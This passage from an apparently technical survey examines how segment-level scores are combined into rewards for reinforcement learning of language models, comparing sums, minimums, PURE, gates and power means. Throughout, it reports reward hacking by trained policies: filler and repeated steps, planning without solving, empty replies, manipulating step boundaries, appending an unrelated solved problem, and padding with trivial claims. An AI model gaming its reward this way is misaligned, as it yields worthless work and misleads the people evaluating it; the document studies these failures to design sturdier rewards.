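| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 4 (error) | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 6 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.6 |

The sum-form return is largest for the first steps because more scores come after them. With a baseline of 0.5, roughly the average of the six returns, the advantages are 1.6, 0.7, −0.1, −1.0, −0.4 and −0.7. Training makes the first two steps more likely and the third slightly less likely, although the third is correct and scores as high as the first. Training with the minimum-form return instead makes every step up to the error less likely.

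Padding also affects the two returns differently. Inserting a trivial step that scores 0.9 just before the error raises the sum-form return of every earlier step by 0.9 but leaves the minimum at −0.6.

A weakness of the minimum-form return is that, when all scores are positive, it can give a step more credit for being worse. Suppose the first of two steps scores 0.80. If the second scores 0.85, the first is the worst step and the second gets a return of 0. If the second scores 0.75, it becomes the worst step and gets a return of 0.75.

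*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact method that avoids this. The first step's reward is its own score, and each later step's reward is the change it makes to the running minimum, which is either zero or negative. In the six-step example, the rewards are 0.9, −0.1, 0, −1.4, 0 and 0, which add up to the minimum of −0.6. In the two-step example, a second step scoring 0.85 gets 0 and one scoring 0.75 gets −0.05, so the better step gets the higher reward. Nägele and colleagues prove that the expected sum of these rewards equals the expected minimum, provided the policy's input includes the running minimum. They tested the method on tasks such as landing a simulated spacecraft, not on language models.

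### Summed scores and repeated steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found that rewarding a policy with the sum of its step scores can make it worse at solving problems. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, rewarding it for correct final answers and adding a PRM's score after every step. Before this training, the model solved 24.9% of the MATH test problems. Training on correct answers alone raised this to 30.6%, but with the summed step scores it fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data.

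The policy had learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing, some only a single word or an emoji. In one example, the opening steps had headings such as "Understand pattern" and scored above 0.9. Later filler steps scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but each still added to the total. The total reached 146, while a correct answer added only 5.

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies:

- Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with 0. Extra steps can then lower the return but never raise it.
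- Delta gives step k the reward rₖ − rₖ₊₁, with no step reward for the final step. When these differences are added up, the later scores cancel, so each step before the last is credited with its own score plus the reward for a correct answer.

Both remedies kept training stable. Clip reached 30.3%, Delta 30.7% and the two together 31.4%. The combination was less than one point better than training on correct answers alone, so the remedies did more to prevent damage than to extract new information from the step scores. Gao and colleagues also compared the rewards of artificially padded solutions and found that a fixed penalty per step and dividing by length could both still favour repetition.

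Similar behaviour has appeared in other tasks. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that learned to repeat identical critiques, which raised its process reward while its outcome reward fell. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) applies a penalty of 0.3 when a solution loops without reaching the correct answer, because policies tend to repeat early steps that earn partial credit. In *T1* (2026), an agent working in a computer terminal earned reward for each test its work passed, and in some experiments its number of turns grew uncontrollably.

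### PURE: training on the minimum

Cheng and colleagues call their method PURE. It obtains an approximate minimum-form return by changing the step scores and leaving the rest of a standard training program as it is. Each score rᵢ becomes

rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

and the program then adds up the later values as usual. The sum of all the new values is the softmax-weighted mean with β = 1/T. At a low temperature T, nearly all the weight goes to the worst step. In the six-step example, T = 0.1 gives returns of about −0.59 for steps 1 to 4 and almost 0 for steps 5 and 6. At T = 1, the returns are 0.00, −0.08, −0.15, −0.22, 0.00 and −0.05, so the error still gets the most blame but the opening steps get much less.

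The researchers trained a PRM on PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked the correctness of each reasoning step. They then trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 problems from MATH, with eight solutions per problem in each round and T = 0.1. One version used only the PRM, another used only the true answers, and a third used the PRM on all problems plus true answers for a tenth of them. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, using the best checkpoint from each run.

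| Starting model | Untrained | PRM only | True answers only | PRM and 10% true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The versions with a PRM needed about 30% as many training steps as the version with true answers to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

With the sum-form return, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, even with true answers added for a tenth of the problems. By step 80, average accuracy had fallen to about 30, below the untrained model's 39.5. With the minimum-form return, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. But when the PRM was the only source of reward, exploitation still appeared at step 270, when the PRM's reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply.

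The best result, 53.3, depends heavily on one small benchmark. On AMC23, which has 40 problems, adding true answers raised accuracy from 60.0% to 82.5%, a difference of nine problems. Without AMC23, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averages 45.4 with the PRM alone and 46.0 with true answers added, while the other two models still gain about 2.5 points from the addition.

The evidence for T = 0.1 is also thin. In a separate comparison, T = 0.1 averaged 45.6, while 0.01 and 1 both averaged 42.8. The lead over 0.01 comes partly from solving two more problems on AMC23 and two more on AIME24, another small benchmark.

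Cheng and colleagues compared the minimum with an ordinary sum, but not with a mean or a sum with an upper limit. A sum also produces much larger returns on long solutions, which alone could destabilise training. Gao and colleagues kept training stable by limiting a sum, so the collapse is strong evidence against unlimited sums but weaker evidence that the minimum is the only good alternative.

### Three kinds of exploitation and their causes

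Cheng and colleagues describe three ways in which policies exploited the reward, each with a different main cause.

The return caused **thinking without solving**. In one nine-step solution from training, the first three steps planned the work and the other six carried it out, with errors. When the step scores were summed, the first step had a return of 2.54. The fourth, a solution step, scored 0.90 but had a return of −0.17 because of the errors after it. Training therefore favoured planning and discouraged attempts at a solution. In a later example, a policy answered a trigonometry problem with seven headed steps describing which identities to use, but never calculated anything.

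One baseline the researchers tried led the policy to write solutions as a single giant step. This baseline subtracted the average reward per step of the other solutions at every remaining step. If that average is 0.2 and two solutions each have a total reward of 0.6, the first step has an advantage of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 in a one-step solution but 0.6 − 6 × 0.2 = −0.6 in a six-step solution. The policy therefore learned to avoid the blank lines that separated steps. PURE instead averages returns over token positions and divides by the maximum permitted length, so the number of steps does not affect the baseline in this way.

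Policies learned to write empty or irrelevant replies, such as "Thank you.", because the PRM gave them high scores. The PRM reads from left to right, so a step's score cannot depend on whether a solution follows. Taking the minimum of the step scores does not correct this, because it cannot penalise missing steps. Cheng and colleagues recommend adding some ground-truth answers, which give such replies no reward.

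Checking solutions against true answers also caused a problem. In one run with doubled PRM rewards, training collapsed at step 365, in only five updates, after the answer checker began accepting long, highly repetitive solutions as correct. Giving such solutions no reward hardly helped, because the policy learned to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition detector missed.

### The same return with another scorer

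*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports independent runs of PURE's code, with three random seeds for each set-up. It compares two PRMs that used the same model and the same solutions from PRM800K. One learned from the human step labels, and the other learned without labels, from a language model's own probabilities.

With the PRM trained on human labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed within 50 training steps, much earlier than in the original study. The policies ended up writing empty or extremely short replies. With the unsupervised PRM, both Qwen2.5-Math models completed training without visibly exploiting it. The smaller one averaged about four points more on three benchmarks than it did with true answers alone.

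The minimum-form return therefore does not guarantee stable training, though the new runs were not an exact replication. They used a PRM from a different base model and twice the learning rate that Cheng and colleagues used for training with a PRM alone.

Adding true answers for 10% of the problems did not reliably help either. When the PRM was trained on human labels, the 1.5-billion-parameter model started exploiting the reward earlier with true answers than without them. The researchers suggest that a larger share or a different weight might work better.

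Qwen2.5-7B exploited the two PRMs in different ways. With the unsupervised PRM, it wrote one correct opening step and stopped. For a problem about a parabola, it wrote only that it would use the two given points, and this sentence scored 0.98. Cheng and colleagues attributed one-step answers to their earlier baseline, but the new runs suggest that a suitable baseline is not enough to prevent them. Under the minimum, adding steps after a good first sentence risks lowering its high score.

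To find out why the two PRMs led to different behaviour, the researchers trained a third by the ordinary supervised method, using labels from the unsupervised PRM. With this third PRM, the policy stopped giving empty replies and instead put its complete solution into one long step. The kind of exploitation thus seems to depend more on the PRM's labels than on its training method.

### One reward for every token

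The minimum can also work as a single reward for the whole output. In *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on medical multiple-choice questions with GRPO, using the lowest step score from a medical PRM as the reward. They trained on the test questions, but without using the answers. Average accuracy over four datasets rose from 63.5% to 74.0%. When the reward was the mean step score instead, the policy learned to get close to the maximum reward while its accuracy fell.

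Fan and colleagues also gave no reward to outputs without a readable answer, which blocks empty replies. Their result suggests that much of the benefit may come from taking the minimum, and less from crediting steps before and after the error differently. Cheng and colleagues did not test the minimum as a single reward, so their experiments cannot separate the two effects.

In GRPO, a single reward gives every token of an output the same advantage, because all the tokens share one baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, can use a baseline that changes as the text progresses, so the advantage can differ from token to token. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trains a reward model to predict the final reward after every token. The change in this prediction shows how much a token helped or hurt. When one response listed a wrong Fibonacci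 number, the prediction dropped sharply at that number and then partly recovered. All the changes add up to the final reward, so extra text gains nothing unless it raises that reward. Using this model as the baseline in PPO reduced peak memory by 27% with no loss of quality.

*Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the credit at the first mistake. A stronger language model, the teacher, finds the first wrong step in each failed solution. That step and everything after it get the usual negative advantage, while the correct steps before it get an advantage near zero. In the six-step example, this puts the blame on steps 4 to 6, whereas the minimum-form return puts it on steps 1 to 4.

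Han and colleagues also ran GRPO with the same teachers judging only whether each solution was correct, which allows a fairly direct comparison with a single reward. Dividing the credit raised average accuracy in mathematics by 1.0 to 3.4 points in all six combinations of policy and teacher. In programming, the gain was between zero and 1.2 points. The location of a mistake therefore provides useful information that a verdict on the whole solution does not.

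Rewarding the correct beginning more strongly made the results worse. When a correct beginning received as much credit as a correct solution, average length rose from 1,506 to 1,959 tokens and accuracy fell from 65.7% to 64.0%. The policy could gain reward by extending the safe part of a solution before attempting the difficult part, much like the policies that planned without solving.

### Step rewards for agents

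An agent may take hundreds of actions before it succeeds or fails, so a single reward gives little information about any one of them. In *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep GRPO's advantage for the final outcome and add a second advantage for each action, calculated by comparing the action's score with the scores of all actions in the group of attempts. This second advantage is positive only if the action's score is above the group's average, not merely above zero.

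The benefit of step scores also depends on where they enter the calculation. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) found only a modest gain from merging them into the reward for the whole attempt, and a larger one from calculating a separate advantage for each step. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), which covers agents whose attempts run to 192,000 tokens, describes a method that still adds up later rewards, with a baseline and penalties for faults such as badly formatted tool calls.

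Step rewards can also stop helping partway through training. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent received a fixed bonus for behaviour such as inspecting its work. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell, because the agent went on gathering evidence and often stopped before producing a final result. Reducing the weight of the bonus to zero between updates 20 and 30 brought the average score on three types of task to 0.568, compared with 0.559 for training on outcomes alone.

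## Segment boundaries and faults that no segment shows

Under every aggregation rule, the reward depends on where the segment boundaries fall, so moving a boundary can change the reward even when the output stays the same. The policy often controls these boundaries through its line breaks, steps or sentences. Some faults, such as a contradiction between two paragraphs, do not appear in any single segment, so no rule can detect them from separate segment scores.

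### The same text with different boundaries

Suppose an answer has three good segments that score 0.95 each and two segments with errors that score 0.05 each. Suppose also that the pieces of a split segment keep its score and that the two bad segments still score 0.05 after merging. The table shows how the reward changes when only the boundaries move. In the last row, the scorer reads the whole answer as one segment and gives it 0.60.

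| Boundaries | Segments | Sum | Mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 2.95 | 0.590 | 0.0021 | 0.05 |
| One good segment split into five | 9 | 6.75 | 0.750 | 0.0017 | 0.05 |
| Two bad segments merged into one | 4 | 2.90 | 0.725 | 0.0429 | 0.05 |
| Everything merged into one | 1 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.6000 | 0.60 |

Splitting a segment into k pieces has the same effect on the reward as adding k − 1 copies of it to the answer, without lengthening the text. When the reward is the mean of the segment scores, splitting segments that score above average and merging those that score below it raises the reward. When the reward is the product, merging the two bad segments multiplies it by 20, because one low score replaces two.

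Neither change affects the minimum. But when the whole answer is a single segment, every rule returns that segment's score. A scorer may well give a mostly good answer a middling score, which here raises the minimum from 0.05 to 0.60.

Weighting each score by its segment's length would keep the mean the same when a segment is split, as long as the pieces keep the original score. A policy could still earn more reward by making its good passages longer.

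### When the policy sets the boundaries

Some methods have the policy mark its own steps. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026), for example, describes a prompt instructing the model to enclose each step in tags. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to write in a similar format and then compared several rewards. Their policies learned both to split and to merge steps.

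Rahman and colleagues compared four rewards. The one that gave the lowest accuracy was 0.4 times the share of steps that the PRM judged correct plus 0.6 times its verdict on the whole solution. The policy learned to break simple operations into many small steps. If one step is wrong, the share of correct steps is 0.75 in a solution with four steps and 0.95 in one with twenty, so the longer solution earns 0.08 more reward. When every solution in a GRPO group fails the overall verdict, this difference alone can determine which of them training makes more likely.

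Another reward gave each step +1 or −1, divided by the number of steps. Under this reward, the policy put its whole solution into one step, which earned 1, while each step of a correct five-step solution earned 0.2. Both solutions total 1, but the method subtracts the group's average step reward from every step, which favours solutions with few steps when that average is positive. One of the baselines that Cheng and colleagues tried also favoured solutions with few steps.

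Two other studies report similar changes:

- In *ExpRL* (2026), a heading marker separated the steps. After training with process rewards, many responses contained one marker or none. The researchers blame a limit on response length, because the number of markers stayed more varied in a run without the limit. That run also used a different version of the model, however.
- *Break the Block* (2026) describes a model that marks the boundaries of its own reasoning blocks. When nothing limited the number of markers, the model raised its reward by inserting them in the middle of a calculation.

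Policies do not always exploit such rewards. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a policy that received a bonus for writing at least three lines of reasoning and wrote about six on average. Correct answers had more lines than incorrect ones (6.5 against 5.5), and more of their lines contained arithmetic, so the policy does not seem to have added filler lines. But the bonus did not grow after the third line, so this is a weak test of rules that reward every segment.

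Developers can also set the boundaries themselves. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) cuts the text by a token budget, so the policy cannot gain by moving its line breaks. A step earns credit only if it raises the model's confidence in the answer above every earlier level, so a repeated step earns nothing. Cutting by token count can still split a calculation. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) notes that cutting at blank lines can also split a step, or leave several unrelated steps together. If a language model does the cutting, it may lose part of the text.

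Even two sensible ways of splitting answers into segments can produce different policies. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with a reward that combined rubric coverage with the share of segments that were both necessary and correct. When they split answers at line breaks instead of by sentence, the trained model's answers were a third longer, and a judge preferred them to the untrained model's in 37.8% of comparisons, compared with 44.0% when splitting by sentence.

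Their full method, FORK, removes the gain from splitting. Each criterion has one point of credit, divided equally among the sentences that address it. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a sentence that alone covers one criterion gets a full point and counts, but if the policy splits it into five, each piece gets 0.2 and none counts. The same can happen to a useful explanation that takes five sentences, unless those sentences also address other criteria.

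### Claims as segments

Research on the factual accuracy of long answers uses claims as segments. FActScore (2023) uses a language model to break a biography into short claims, then checks each against Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, so it is a mean of zeros and ones.

The score depends on how the language model splits a sentence into claims. *Core* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) discusses a sentence stating that Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969. A model might extract four claims from it: the full statement, the statement without the year, that Collins was the Command Module Pilot, and that Collins was a pilot. If the sentence gave the wrong year, the last three claims would still be true and it would score 75%, whereas it would score zero if treated as a single claim.

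Claim extraction also varies between runs. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, 2026) extracted claims from each response twice and got identical lists for fewer than half of the responses.

A model can raise its share of true claims by stating the obvious or repeating itself. To demonstrate this, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B to write biographies in each of these styles. They also tested a filter, Core, that drops any claim implied by another and favours claims that are more informative than generic facts, such as that the person exists.

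| Style of biography | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Trivial claims | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Repeated claims | 78.0% | 21.9% |

The models imitated examples written to exploit the score, so the experiment does not show whether a policy would discover these styles during reinforcement learning.

F1@K, a measure from 2024, also considers how much a response covers. If S of its T claims are supported, precision is P = S/T, recall is R = min(1, S/K), and the score is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). K is the same for every response in a dataset. With K = 20, a response with a single true claim scores 0.10, while one with 15 true claims out of 20 scores 0.75. Trivial and repeated claims still count towards K.

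Any such measure also needs a convention for responses without claims, where precision would be 0/0. Amatya and colleagues set precision to zero in that case. One of their models often gave one-word answers, and its average precision on a set of general questions was 0.101. Leaving out the responses without claims raised the average to 0.781.

### Training on the share of true claims

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used claim scores as a reinforcement learning reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions that ask for facts, with a reward of up to three parts:

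S/(T + 1) + λ ln(1 + S) + μW

The first part is close to precision, and the second rewards making more true claims. W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer over a reference model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The table gives averages over six test sets. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which another judge, GPT-4o, preferred the answer over the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | True claims | Win rate |
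|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

When rewarded for precision alone, the policy made far fewer false claims, but its win rate with the judge fell. Adding the reward for detail improved both factual measures and lowered the win rate further. Chen and colleagues found that the policy was adding true but general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

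Chen and colleagues also warn that rewarding precision can lead to very short answers, but that did not happen in this run. The 1 added to the denominator may be part of the reason, since an answer with no false claims earns 0.50 if it makes one true claim and 0.98 if it makes 50.

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce the training with a tenth of the published number of updates. Precision on biographies rose by only about one point, which is weak evidence of what the full training would achieve. They did confirm the reward's weakness, which is that it rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims in a response. About 36% of the trained policy's biographies contained such claims, at the low end among the methods that wrote long answers, so the short training does not seem to have made the problem worse.

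A stricter rule can have the opposite effect. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares three rewards. The first is 1 only if every sentence of an answer has support, which is the minimum of yes-or-no verdicts on the sentences. The second rewards covering a checklist of key points written for each question. The third gives half its weight to full support, 40% to the checklist and 10% to a comparison with the original model's answer.

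| Model | Reward | Fully supported answers | Checklist coverage | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Every sentence supported | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Checklist only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Combination | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | None | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Every sentence supported | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 |
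| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Checklist only | 14.9% | 52.8% | 34.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Combination | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 |

When one unsupported sentence removed the whole reward, both policies wrote less and left out more of what the question required. The checklist reversed this but made unsupported sentences more common. Combining the two rewards improved support and coverage in both models, though each improved less than under the best single reward for that measure.

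### Quotations chosen for their rarity

In *LongR* (Yu, Chen et al., 2026), the segments are passages that a policy quotes from a long document while answering a question about it. A second language model, the verifier, measures how much easier each quotation is to predict given the question and the document. If L₀ is the average surprise per token without the question and document, and L₁ is the average with them, the absolute gain is L₀ − L₁ and the relative gain is 1 − L₁/L₀. The reward includes the mean gain over all distinct quotations.

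Suppose a plainly worded quotation has L₀ = 2.0 and L₁ = 0.2, and an obscure one has L₀ = 6.0 and L₁ = 1.5. The absolute gain is 1.8 for the plain quotation and 4.5 for the obscure one, but the relative gains are 0.90 and 0.75. The absolute measure therefore scores rare wording higher even when the document explains a smaller share of it.

Yu and colleagues report that policies trained on the absolute gain tended to produce needlessly wordy or esoteric quotations. On LongBench v2, a test of questions about long documents, Qwen3-8B scored 32.8 when trained only on format and correct answers, 32.4 with the absolute gain added and 36.2 with the relative gain added instead. For Qwen3-4B, the scores were 30.4, 31.6 and 35.4. Both versions averaged the segment scores, so the improvement from absolute to relative gain came from changing how each segment was scored.

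The relative gain may still reward quotations that don't help answer the question, because the verifier can predict any passage copied word for word more easily once it has the document.

### What no aggregation rule can detect

Let the reward of an output y be R(y) = f(s₁, …, sₙ), where f is any aggregation rule. If another output y′ has the same segment scores in the same order, then

R(y) = f(s₁, …, sₙ) = R(y′)

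The rule receives the same input for both outputs, so it returns the same reward. Best-of-N then can't rank one above the other, and GRPO gives both the same advantage. This is true for every f that uses only the scores, including learned weightings. An attention mechanism that also takes the text as input can give the two outputs different rewards, because it is partly a scorer itself.

If two outputs have the same number of segments and no segment score differs between them by more than 0.01, neither the mean nor the minimum can differ by more than 0.01, so small differences in segment scores hardly help to distinguish the outputs.

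**Misleading order.** True statements can suggest a false story when they are rearranged. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of a man whose violence led to a breakup, after which the woman went out with someone else. In another order, the same events suggest that her outing provoked the violence. The paper's benchmark, MontageLie, contains 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, each with rearranged versions that keep the events but change the story.

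FActScore distinguished accurate summaries from misleading ones with an AUC of 50.5%, hardly better than guessing. We would expect this from the argument above, since every claim in both versions is true. GPT-4o-mini did only somewhat better when it judged complete summaries, reaching 64.2%, although stronger models would probably improve on that.

Zheng and colleagues also built DoveScore, which separates events from descriptions and multiplies the share of true events by an order score, defined as one minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. If a text presents events 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the order 1, 3, 2, 4, one of the six pairs is in the wrong order and the order score is 5/6. With GPT-4o-mini used for every step, DoveScore reached 65.3%, but only 57.9% on the versions with the fewest changes.

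A scorer that reads paragraphs separately can miss contradictions between them. A medical guide may recommend one dose in paragraph 5 and a different one in paragraph 35, and both paragraphs can score well if each dose is plausible for some patients. A policy that doesn't know a fact can even gain reward by stating every possibility. Jiang and colleagues note that claiming both heads and tails for the same coin toss gets half credit. Core gives no credit if the extracted claims include the combined statement that the coin landed on both sides, but that statement may never be extracted if the two claims come from distant sentences.

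A paragraph that the policy leaves out has no score, so no rule for combining segment scores can distinguish a missing essential warning from a missing optional remark that would have scored the same.

**Harm in combination.** An answer can help someone cause harm by combining pieces of information that are each harmless. If a scorer evaluates each piece alone, nothing in the piece justifies a high harm score. Giving every piece a moderate score doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an output is harmful only if it contains both A and B, and each scores 0.5 for harm. The total is 1 when both appear, but it is also 1 when A appears twice. mi-Net also failed on a combination of this kind in Raff and Holt's harder test.

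### Scoring in context and judging the whole

The limit applies only if the segment scores are the same, so one remedy is to let the scorer read the surrounding text. The paragraph with the second dose can then get a low score because it contradicts the first. But if the scorer reads only what comes before each segment, the contradiction can lower only the later paragraph's score, even if the earlier dose is the wrong one.

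Scoring segments in context also takes more computation. A judge that rereads the complete output for each of 40 equally long paragraphs processes 40 times as much text as one that reads each paragraph once. Comparing all pairs of paragraphs takes 780 comparisons for 40 paragraphs and 79,800 for 400, and a harmful combination may involve more than two paragraphs. A PRM avoids most of this work by scoring all the steps in one reading.

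Scoring segments in context also makes it easier for other parts of the output to influence their scores. A reassuring paragraph could raise the score of a dangerous one, and in very long texts the scorer may miss the dangerous passage, as many guardrails did in the LongGuard tests.

Another remedy is to add a judgment of the whole output, as Chen and colleagues did. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise describes a factuality reward with an added preference score for the complete answer and a penalty for length. A checklist can cover missing content, such as the warning, but only if its author thought of it in advance. Filtering out irrelevant claims is less reliable. When Amatya and colleagues checked such a filter against human judgments, it was correct on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

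Ryu and colleagues also tested using a judge's preference as the entire reward. The judge compared each answer with one from the untrained model, considering rubric coverage, necessity and factual correctness together. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions.

| Reward | Rubric coverage | Sentences both necessary and correct | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
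| None | 22.6% | 46.6% | – |
| Rubric coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% |
| Judge's preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% |

Training on the judge's preference avoided the decline in quality but gave up more than 60% of the gain in coverage. FORK kept more of that gain but required checking every sentence. The win rates depend on the evaluating judge's instructions. With different instructions, they rose to 80.8% for the judge's preference and 84.8% for FORK.

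A policy can also exploit a judgment of the whole output. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded only the PRM's final verdict and set no format rules, the policy appended an unrelated problem it had already solved. The PRM judged that problem instead and gave a perfect score, while accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero. The researchers then required a single final answer with nothing after it.

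The weight of the overall judgment also matters. In Chen and colleagues' reward, the judge's preference for an answer adds 0.1. At the start of reinforcement learning, the model's answers contained roughly 18 true claims out of 32. Adding ten true but irrelevant claims to such an answer raises the precision part of the reward by 0.106, slightly more than the 0.1 the answer loses if the judge then rejects it. Once 30 of 40 claims are true, the same ten claims add only 0.053.

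## Vetoes, gates and other mixed rules

A developer can average the segment scores for ordinary quality and add a separate rule for severe faults. This combination is meant to rank Guide A, the uniformly sound medical guide, above Guide B, which has better paragraphs but one dangerous dose. It is also meant to keep rewarding small improvements throughout a sound guide. Some mixed rules lose their protection against severe faults as a text gets longer.

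### Results for the two guides

The table applies seven rules to the two guides. In its last column, Guide B has 60 extra paragraphs that each score 0.95. For the gate, ten of the original 40 paragraphs are essential, including the one on doses. E is the mean score of the essential paragraphs and X is the mean score of all the others. The value of g is 1 if every essential paragraph scores at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

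| Rule | Formula | Guide A | Guide B | Guide B, padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | mean if every sᵢ ≥ 0.2, otherwise 0 | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate | (E + gX) / 2 | 0.900 | 0.430 | 0.430 |
| Cap of 0.90 | mean of min(sᵢ, 0.90) | 0.900 | 0.879 | 0.892 |
| Floor of 0.50 | mean of max(sᵢ, 0.50) | 0.900 | 0.939 | 0.946 |
| Geometric mean | (s₁ × … × sₙ)^(1/n) | 0.900 | 0.883 | 0.922 |
| Harmonic mean | n / (1/s₁ + … + 1/sₙ) | 0.900 | 0.655 | 0.805 |
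| Mean of the worst four | sum of the four lowest sᵢ / 4 | 0.900 | 0.725 | 0.725 |

The cap works because Guide B's good paragraphs can no longer score high enough to offset the dangerous one. The capped mean stays below 0.90 however much padding the policy adds. But a cap of 0.93 would be too high, because Guide B would get 0.908 and win. A cap also removes any reward for improving a paragraph that has already reached it.

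A floor limits how much one low score can reduce the combined score. This helps when the low score is a scoring error, but it limits the penalty for a dangerous paragraph just as much, so Guide B scores higher.

Padding doesn't affect the mean of the worst four because the number four is fixed. If the rule averaged the worst 10% of segments, Guide B would overtake Guide A at just over 180 paragraphs. Averaging four scores also reduces the effect of scoring errors. If 40 paragraphs all have a true score of 0.90 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected result is about 0.73, compared with 0.68 for the minimum. Long texts still score lower than short ones of the same quality, since the expected result for ten such paragraphs is 0.81.

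### How the geometric mean dilutes a fault

The geometric and harmonic means both belong to the family of power means:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The power mean is the ordinary mean at p = 1 and the harmonic mean at p = −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity.

If Guide B has n paragraphs, the logarithm of its geometric mean is

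ln 0.95 − (ln 19) / n

The second term is the penalty for the dangerous dose, which scores 0.05 instead of 0.95, a factor of 19. It shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as the penalty under the ordinary mean does, but it starts larger, so the geometric mean only slows dilution. Under the geometric mean, Guide B overtakes Guide A once it adds 15 paragraphs that score 0.95. It needs 285 such paragraphs under the harmonic mean and about eight million at p = −5. A strongly negative p therefore protects against padding in practice, but it also makes the reward almost as sensitive to scoring errors as the minimum is.

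### Making a sum behave like "and"

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, changed the scores before adding them up. They had separate Bradley–Terry reward models for properties such as helpfulness and harmlessness. For each property i, they compared the response's reward rᵢ with the reward rᵢʳᵉᶠ of a reference response that is good enough, and used the sum

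u = ln σ(r₁ − r₁ʳᵉᶠ) + … + ln σ(rₘ − rₘʳᵉᶠ)

Each σ term is the probability that a person prefers the response to the reference on that property, so the sum is the logarithm of the product of these terms. If the judgments on different properties are independent for a given response, that product is the probability that the response is good on all of them.

Suppose one response beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both properties, and another with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw rewards have the same total, so a plain sum scores them equally. The products of their probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so the transformed sum favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

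The transformation also limits the gain from improving a response that is already good. In Wang and colleagues' set-up, raising the probability of beating the reference from 0.99 to 0.999 makes a response about ten times as likely under the raw reward, but only 1% more likely under the transformed one. In experiments with a small PaLM 2 model, summing the transformed rewards improved helpfulness and harmlessness together more than summing the raw rewards did, at every strength of the KL penalty.

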